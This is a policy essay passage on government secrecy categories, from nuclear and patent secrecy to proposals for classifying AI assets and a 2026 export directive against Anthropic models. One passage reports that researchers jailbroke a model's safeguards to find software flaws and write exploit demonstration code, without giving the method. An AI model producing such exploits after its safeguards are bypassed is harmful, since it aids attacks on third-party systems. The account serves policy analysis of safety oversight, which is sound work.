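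Their suit also argued that the order violated their freedom of speech. The Air Force had already lifted the order, so the court found no continuing injury and dismissed that part of the case. An inventor who sues while an order is in force may face a different obstacle, since the government can ask the court to exclude secret evidence or dismiss the claim.

An applicant can also petition the patent office to lift a secrecy order, but the office passes the petition to the defence agencies to decide. It expects only about five such petitions a year, although thousands of orders are in force.

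### Security details at commercial nuclear plants

Congress created another category, Safeguards Information, in 1980. It covers unclassified security details at nuclear sites, such as guard plans, alarm layouts and the location of certain equipment a saboteur would target. The NRC sets the rules, which apply to private companies that run power plants. A detail qualifies if disclosing it could significantly raise the chance of theft or sabotage.

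A floor plan showing where a camera can't see is worthless to another power company, so disclosing it would cause no commercial loss (C = 0). The operator must still lock it in a secure container, keep it off computers that unauthorised people can reach through a network, and show it only to people who need it and have passed a background check. The operator pays for these measures without compensation, as part of running a licensed plant.

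The category has limits that secrecy orders lack. The NRC must apply the minimum restrictions needed, and the act does not let it withhold the routes and quantities of nuclear waste shipments. The criteria are public, so an operator can work out what it has to protect. A document leaves the category once its contents no longer meet the criteria, but no one has to check by a fixed date.

### Categories that protect an economy

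Governments have also created secrecy categories for mainly commercial reasons. South Korea's 2006 law on industrial technology lets the industry minister designate "national core technologies" after a committee review. These are technologies of high economic value or growth potential whose leak abroad could seriously harm national security or the economy. The published list has more than 70 entries, including methods for making memory chips, display panels and electric car batteries.

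An owner must control access to a listed technology and supervise the staff who handle it. The owner needs the minister's approval to export technology developed with public money. It must report other exports in advance, and the minister can block them. Similar rules apply to foreign takeovers. The law provides no compensation for a lost sale. An owner can ask whether its technology is on the list, and the minister can remove an entry after another committee review.

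This differs from ordinary trade secret protection because the state counts losses to companies other than the owner. Suppose a battery maker expects to lose $300 million if a foreign company obtains its production method, and the foreign company offers $400 million for it. The owner would sell. If the sale would also cost Korean suppliers and other manufacturers $500 million, the country would be $400 million worse off, so the minister would have an economic reason to block it even if nobody believed the method was dangerous.

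The category has also affected people seeking safety information. In 2018, when former Samsung workers and their supporters requested reports on chemical exposure at the company's chip plants, the ministry found that some of the reports contained national core technology. Parliament amended the law the next year to bar public bodies from disclosing information about listed technologies, except where disclosure would not harm national security or the economy. A worker with cancer and a competing chip maker might want the same information for very different reasons, but a category that protects the economy gives officials little reason to treat them differently.

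The United States has considered a separate economic category for secrecy. In 2012, after the House of Representatives raised the idea, the US Patent and Trademark Office asked whether it should withhold patents to protect "economic security", meaning that American firms should get the full benefit of their research spending. Industry groups objected that inventors would lose access to technical information and that companies would move their research abroad or stop filing patents. Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, notes that officials raised similar worries in 1945 when they discussed peacetime secrecy orders. Congress did not adopt the economic category.

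China's Data Security Law of 2021 classifies data for both security and economic reasons. It ranks data by their importance to economic and social development and by the harm that a leak, alteration or misuse could do. "Core data" are those that concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. "Important data" are the level below, and ministries and regional authorities draw up catalogues of them. In the car industry, important data include traffic flows that reflect economic activity, records from charging networks, and personal information about more than 100,000 people.

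A company with important data must put someone in charge of the data's security, assess the risks regularly and report the results. It also needs a government security assessment before sending the data abroad. A company that mishandles core data can be fined up to 10 million yuan and lose its business licence. The law provides no compensation, and data leave the category when the authorities revise a catalogue.

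The boundaries were unclear at first because the law took effect before most of the catalogues existed. Rules issued in 2024 gave some relief to exporters, who no longer have to seek an assessment for data as "important" unless the authorities have told them, or announced publicly, that the data are important.

| Category | Who defines it | What triggers it | What the owner must do | Compensation | How an item leaves |
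|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data (US) | Congress; Energy Department decides on private work | Creating data on weapons, special nuclear material or nuclear energy | Limit access and follow an approved security plan | No general right | Officials find no undue risk; never automatic |
| Patent secrecy orders (US) | Heads of defence and other agencies | Filing a patent application | Withhold the invention, or limit its export | Claim for damage or government use | Agency lifts or does not renew the order |
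| Safeguards Information (US) | NRC | Holding details of a nuclear site's security | Lock up documents and vet readers | None | Details no longer meet the criteria |
| National core technology (South Korea) | Industry minister, after committee review | Holding a listed technology | Control access; seek approval for or report exports | None for lost sales | Minister changes the list |
| Important and core data (China) | Ministries and regional authorities | Holding data that officials have listed or notified | Assess risks; pass a review before export | None | Authorities revise the catalogue |

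### Slow release and lost investment

Officials who decide on secrecy have little reason to lift it, because they may be blamed for a leak but rarely for a delay. American procedure during the Second World War made secrecy even harder to lift. Any one of the four agencies that reviewed sensitive patent applications could impose a secrecy order, but all four had to agree to lift it, which could take two to six months. Gross quotes a wartime official who described the "natural tendency" to "play it safe" and leave orders in place.

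Most wartime patent secrecy orders ended only because the government made release the default. In August 1945 agencies were given 90 days to list the inventions they wanted to keep secret, and on 30 November the patent office lifted all the other orders. More than 11,000 applications had received an order during the war, and by the end of the year fewer than 800 orders remained, mostly on nuclear energy. At the 2024 rate of 40 releases a year, lifting today's orders would take about 160 years.

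Restricted Data has a similar problem. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a panel at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told the Department of Energy in 2003 that earlier classification decisions were "not unwarranted" but might have been somewhat different if officials had foreseen the post-Cold War world. This mild criticism from people inside the system concerns changed circumstances more than careless labelling.

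A secrecy order may also be lifted too late to help the invention's owner. When the Federation of American Scientists asked whether any invention released from an order in 2018 had since received a patent, the patent office had no record of one.

Gross used the wartime programme to measure how secrecy affects investment. Compared with firms that had received few secrecy orders in a field, firms that had received many moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Some stopped patenting for a time. Secrecy most harmed firms outside the war effort, which had no military customer for inventions they couldn't sell to the public, and it harmed large firms less. Later patents were also less likely to cite inventions that had been secret for a long time, and closer study suggested that some of the improvements that would normally have followed never happened.

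Secrecy did achieve its purpose. Gross found that new technical terms in the titles of secret patents rarely appeared in other patents or publications until after the war. He does not measure the benefit and the cost in the same units, so his results don't show whether the programme was worthwhile. About one application in 25 received a secrecy order in the period he studied, compared with about one in 5,000 between 2005 and 2015. The effect on the whole economy is therefore probably much smaller now, although an individual inventor may lose just as much.

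### Chilled research and free speech

Secrecy orders have also been applied to academic research. In 1978, at the NSA's request, the patent office imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and another on the inventors of a voice scrambler. Officials lifted both within months after public criticism. These were legal orders with criminal penalties, unlike the pause in cryptography research that the NSA reportedly requested from OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

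A government order that blocks speech in advance is a "prior restraint", which American courts presume to be unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, the government's own classified history of the Vietnam War. Nestor argues that the case for silencing a private inventor should be even weaker, because the information never belonged to the government. She accepts that some inventions are dangerous enough to justify an order, and that the act as a whole may be constitutional. But courts rarely rule on the constitutional question, as the Damnjanovics found. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect proposals for classifying AI research to face the same prior restraint objection.

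Secrecy orders also miss many inventions. American law lets inventors disclose an invention and still apply for a patent within a year, and a reform that took effect in 2013 widened this exception, especially for disclosures abroad. An order can therefore come after the inventor has described the invention in public. Gross adds that firms may avoid applying for patents because they don't want to risk an order. Companies don't submit their trade secrets to the patent office, so the office doesn't screen them, however dangerous they are.

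## Government-defined categories for AI assets

No US law classifies AI research the way the Atomic Energy Act classifies nuclear research. But since January 2025, officials and members of Congress have tried or proposed several ways for the government to decide which AI assets are sensitive. A government can override a developer's protection tiers by limiting who may receive an asset or by requiring a minimum level of security for it. The US measures have mostly done the first. Only one of these is publicly known to have forced a developer to act against its own judgement.

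### The 2025 export rule on model weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, an export regulation mainly about advanced chips. The rule also added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the Commerce Department's list of controlled technology, under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. A company would have needed a licence to send these weights abroad, with exceptions mainly for companies based in the United States and 18 allied countries.

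The entry covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. It exempted open-weight models and closed models less powerful than the best open-weight one. The second exemption fits the idea of judging a model by the hazard it adds to that of models already openly available.

The threshold is only a rough guide to danger. It would have required a licence for a huge model that was no help with weapons or hacking, but not for a specialised biology model trained with far less computing power, however useful that model was for designing pathogens. It would also have become outdated quickly, because better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability.

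The rule also exempted published weights, so a developer would have needed a licence to send weights privately to one foreign hospital but not to release them to everyone in the world. The exemption reflects a general principle of export law, which mostly does not restrict published information, but it excluded the most complete form of disclosure from the rule.

ECCN 4E091 would have overridden a developer's commercial decisions, such as running its best model in a data centre in a country not covered by the exceptions. It would not generally have required the developer to protect the weights better against theft at home.

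In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with the rule, Commerce announced that it would rescind it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* quotes the department's explanation that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

### Defence contracts and a proposed playbook

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Department of Defense to write a security framework for the AI it buys and to put its requirements into the department's contracts. The assets the framework protects include source code, weights, development methods and algorithms, training data, and the software that developers use to evaluate a system. This definition comes closer than ECCN 4E091 to covering all the assets a developer holds.

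The requirements apply only through military contracts, so a developer can avoid them by declining the work. But a company that sells the same model to the military and the public may find it simplest to protect every copy of the weights to the military standard. Another part of the law directs the NSA to write voluntary guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign states.

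The proposed Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House in June 2025, would have the NSA write a "playbook" for protecting advanced AI. The agency would identify the components and information that would most help a hostile state make progress if it obtained them. It would also consider which protections would need heavy government involvement, up to building the most sensitive systems in a secure government facility. The playbook would not bind companies. Congress had not passed the bill when it enacted the defence act.

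The bill's test is similar to a test of commercial loss. C measures how much one company would lose from a competitor's gain. The playbook would rate assets by how much a competing country would gain from them, so it might rank a training recipe above a dangerous-capability test set, as a company would.

### The order of 2 June 2026

In the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump created a category for whole models, the "covered frontier model". He gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold at which a model falls into the category.

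This category follows the safety rationale, since a model's price and training cost do not affect whether it qualifies, but it covers only the danger from hacking. A model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify unless it was also good at hacking. The order does not classify weights, code or training methods separately from the model.

Developers can ask the government whether a model qualifies. They can then give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. The order requires officials to protect the company's confidential information and intellectual property while they have the model.

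All of this is voluntary. The order rules out using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory licence or preclearance requirement. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, denies that the administration is in the business of "picking winners and losers". Trump called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A developer that learns its model is covered has no new duty under the order and can release the model the next day.

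However, the order also left agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

### The directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against misuse in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer, and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, who could use it to find flaws in their own systems.

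On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence for any transfer of two of its models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The restriction applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

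Lutnick gave no details of the security concern. It emerged that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic complied with the directive but objected to it in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that the same standard would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry. It supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

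Officials saw the jailbreak as much more serious. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model.

Anthropic later tested the claim with something like the marginal-hazard test. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that eight other models, including its small Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the demonstration added almost nothing to what attackers could already do. Anthropic obviously stood to benefit from this result, and a trick that unlocks a harmless task might also unlock a dangerous one, but the government has not published evidence that this trick did.

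On 26 June, Commerce exempted a list of approved organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those organisations' foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported that about 100 organisations regained access. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

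Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. It also promised to give officials earlier access to some future models and to tell them about serious jailbreaks. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). That is hard to reconcile with an order that had disclaimed preclearance four weeks earlier. Kahn (2026) concluded in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* that the United States had a licensing system and did not want to admit it.

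A person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, but that review did not protect the company from the directive either.

The episode shows that the government can override a developer's commercial interest in a single evening, without classifying anything. The directive did not require Anthropic to strengthen its protection of the weights. Inside the company, it cut off access for foreign employees whom Anthropic had trusted with the models, but an American employee planning a theft would have kept their access.

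### Whether access to a model is an export

The directive's legal basis was uncertain. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell one company, privately and with immediate effect, that it needs a licence. The department had mostly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that Lutnick cited. One concerns military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, although his restriction applied to foreigners from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that Commerce had never used that power.

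Under American export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". Anthropic's customers receive answers to their questions but never see the model's weights, architecture or code. The Commerce Department wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The essay therefore considers it a stretch to treat a chatbot conversation as a release of the model.

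Commerce could reply that competitors can copy some of a model's abilities by training on its answers. The essay notes that similar reasoning failed for software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed export rules do not cover that version.

Rozenshtein finds the government's legal theory plausible on its face but distinguishes three things the government might control. Weights fit the law best, since they are the technology itself, but controlling them would not affect ordinary users, who never receive them. Particular answers from a model could also qualify if they contain controlled technical information. The legal basis for controlling all access to a running model is the most doubtful. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law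 did not reach that far.

Controls on models' answers could affect developers even without a new letter. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that the law already covers controlled technical data, whether an engineer or a model wrote it. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers straightforward questions. Every model produced information in at least one category that an expert thought the arms-export rules would probably cover. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct. If this reading of the law is right, a government category already applies to some chatbot answers, and developers can be liable for them even if a user tricked the model.

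A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so a court may never decide whether they were legal.

### After the directive

While the Fable controls were still in force, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI did so on 26 June, but objected to making this kind of process the "long-term default". The request was legally voluntary, but it is harder to refuse a government that has just shut down a competitor's product. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, makes the general point that "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded".

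Officials finished the voluntary framework by 1 August but did not publish it. Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, reported that the White House had shown it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to release it.

Neither the government nor a developer has to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed that it had submitted Astra. The framework was still unpublished when Conner (2026) wrote about it on 13 October in *The Many Open Questions*. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, or whether participating developers could still share their models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests American models.

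Similarly, the NSA reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic in private to pause their cryptography research, and the companies could refuse.

### Classifying AI research

The proposals to classify AI research would go further than any of these measures. Mark and Scher describe a system in which Congress would let agencies classify dangerous AI research, even when it is privately conducted and funded, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear research. Anyone who published classified findings could face penalties like those for leaking other government secrets. The system would aim to protect public safety by keeping training methods from people who might misuse them, but it would cover algorithmic insights that developers already guard for commercial reasons.

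Supporters can point to a success that predates government control of nuclear secrecy. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists agreed to withhold some of their results. One unpublished paper showed that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which makes graphite an excellent moderator (the material that slows neutrons in a reactor to sustain the chain reaction). German scientists mismeasured this property, ruled out graphite and turned to heavy water, but never obtained enough of it.

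In AI, by contrast, many companies in several countries are looking for the same improvements, and a cheap experiment is often enough to check one. American classification could not stop a Chinese laboratory from finding and publishing a secret method a few months later, in which case secrecy would protect the public for less time than it did with the graphite result.

The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, is the main legal obstacle in the United States. Courts first have to decide whether the material is speech. Mark and Scher rely heavily on the 1990s case of Daniel Bernstein, who wrote an encryption program and argued that he should not need an arms-export licence to publish it. A Ninth Circuit panel treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, but did not extend this to code that only machines read. The ruling is not binding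 because the court withdrew it before the case ended.

Mark and Scher infer that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but probably not weights, which people don't read. This makes it easier for the government to restrict weights than methods, even though a thief can reuse a method for every later model. Academic research has the strongest protection, and commercial research may have less.

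If the material is speech, courts may uphold a licensing system that has safeguards such as short deadlines and prompt review by a judge. A direct ban on publication is a prior restraint, and to defend one the government has to show a "direct, immediate, and irreparable" threat to the public.

An expensive technique that makes all training cheaper would be unlikely to pass that test, because its harm depends on what many other people do later. A short method that made a free model very good at breaking into hospital computer systems might come closer. The government therefore has a stronger constitutional case for keeping the most hazardous methods secret, and a method's commercial value does not help that case.

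Classifying AI assets would need a new law, because courts expect clear authority from Congress before an agency makes decisions of great economic importance. Agencies also make rules slowly, so an insight that is valuable for six months could become public before a rule covered it. Prosecuting a leak might require the government to reveal more of the secret at trial, which is one reason officials often handle leaks through internal discipline.

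The SILEX case suggests that classification would burden universities and companies that want to publish more than companies that already keep their methods secret.

### Should governments override developers' tiers?

The main argument for government override is that a developer pays for protection while most of the harm from a theft falls on other people, so the developer will tend to spend too little. Governments may also know about foreign hacking plans that companies don't know about. A rule that applied to every American developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being the only careful one, although foreign competitors would be free to ignore it.

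The rules themselves can be public. Officials have good reason to hide the questions in a cyber test, but that reason does not apply to a general description of the threshold, the names of the responsible officials or the way to appeal. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), five senators asked the administration for its criteria, legal authority and appeal process, with a classified annex if necessary. *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Congressman Liccardo, 2026) describes a similar, earlier request by four House members from both parties. The European Union has published such rules in its AI Act, which sets out when officials may demand access to a model.

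Secret rules also favour large firms, which are more likely to have seen them. A trusted relationship with the government can bring contracts, and RUSI suggests that giving officials early access could become a commercial advantage. The cost of security requirements also weighs more on small firms, since $20 million matters much more to a start-up than to OpenAI. But a general exemption for small firms would be a mistake, because a start-up with a model that can break into power grids is as dangerous as a large company with the same model. Governments could instead offer small firms secure storage or share the cost.

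Over-classification is the objection with the most historical support. The wartime patent programme and the slow release of nuclear secrets show that officials rarely hurry to lift restrictions. Over-classifying AI assets could mean losing customers as well as research. The senators warned that unpredictable limits on American models would push customers towards Chinese ones, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the Fable suspension. The price may have risen for other reasons, but the general worry is sound, because customers of a suspended model need a replacement at once.

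Expiry dates would help, as they did when the patent office lifted most wartime orders in 1945. Export law already allows officials to remove controls when foreign companies sell something comparable. For AI, officials would have to compare dangerous abilities rather than overall ability.

There is already reason to worry about political use. In February 2026 the Pentagon named Anthropic a supply chain risk after a dispute over using its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. When Commerce issued the June directive, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Politics may not have caused the directive, since Amazon had reported a real jailbreak and Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks. But outsiders cannot rule out a political motive, because the government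 never published its evidence.

A law that defined a category could reduce this problem. Lutnick could act against one company because his powers were broad and nobody had written down what made a model too dangerous. With public criteria, a company could show a judge that a competitor's equally capable model had not been restricted. A few days before the directive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for a government power to block dangerous models, with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

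Developers could also lose many of their best researchers under restrictions based on nationality. Rozenshtein notes that a control on weights could bar the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Universities and defence companies handle this with technology control plans, which combine vetting, training and access logs. They assess each person's access instead of excluding everyone with a foreign passport. The plans also provide some defence against citizens who steal. They do not help if the law forbids foreigners from seeing the asset without a licence, as the June directive did.

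### A fixed list, a capability test or a minimum tier

A government could define the category by listing technologies, by testing models' capabilities, or by setting a minimum level of protection for any asset whose theft would endanger the public. The table applies these designs to four assets. The list resembles ECCN 4E091 and the capability test resembles the June 2026 order, except that both would impose duties in these designs.

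| Asset | Fixed list | Capability test for hacking | Minimum tier based on hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a new frontier model | Covered if training used enough computing power | Covered if the model scores high enough | Strict protection |
| Old weights with a rare ability in biology | Exempt once an open model is stronger overall | Not covered unless the model is also good at hacking | Strict protection |
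| Cheap method that makes free models better at break-ins | Not covered | Not covered, because it is not a model | Strict protection if officials recognise the danger |
| Product launch plan | Not covered | Not covered | Company's choice |

A company can easily tell whether a fixed list applies to it, and a court can check. But officials have to keep updating the list, and a developer can sometimes avoid it by changing a design. A government could add methods to a list, as South Korea does for chips and batteries, but describing an unpublished AI method precisely enough to list it might reveal the method.

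A capability test comes closer to measuring hazard, and a better test would cover biology as well as hacking. Nobody can apply it until a model exists, so it can't protect a training run from its first day unless developers predict the result. The category would also depend on the quality of the test, and a developer that wanted to avoid the category might not try hard to bring out a model's full ability. Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreaks scores how far the attacker gets beyond what existing tools allow, which would be useful in any such test.

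Under a minimum tier, the government would set the least protection a developer must give a dangerous asset, and the developer could give it more. The developer could put a commercial asset, such as its launch plan, in any tier. This is close to the two-label system, with the government setting the lowest acceptable safety label and leaving the commercial label to the developer.

The earlier spending model gives a rough idea of the gain. In its example, a firm that ignored public harm would spend nothing on securing superseded weights. A legal minimum of $20 million would cut the chance of theft from 20% to 2.7%, and the total expected cost to the firm and the public from $404 million to about $75 million. The ideal minimum, $37 million, would cut the total to $47 million. A $60 million minimum would be higher than ideal, but the total would still be only $61 million, so in this case a minimum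 that is too high does much less harm than none.

Labeling an asset that doesn't need it costs less than failing to label one that does, but the costs add up. If officials required the same $20 million of protection for a business plan that was worth $50 million to its owner and whose theft would harm no one else, the expected cost would rise from $10 million to about $21 million. About 29 such mistakes would cancel the gain from protecting the old weights once. The calculation leaves out slower research and lost staff, which could make each mistake much more expensive.

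A workable law might combine parts of all three designs. Congress could list the types of asset that officials may consider, such as weights, test sets and unpublished vulnerabilities, and use capability tests to decide which models' weights fall into the category. The law would set a minimum tier, which would stop applying once the asset no longer added to what attackers could do. The NRC's rules on Safeguards Information already work roughly this way for nuclear plants, using public criteria to identify which documents must be kept secret.

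Cheap methods would remain the hardest case. They may need protection soon after discovery, before any official has heard of them, and the discoverer may be a student who has already told a friend. A rule making such methods secret from creation would solve the timing problem, but it would also restrict people who had no idea they had found anything dangerous.
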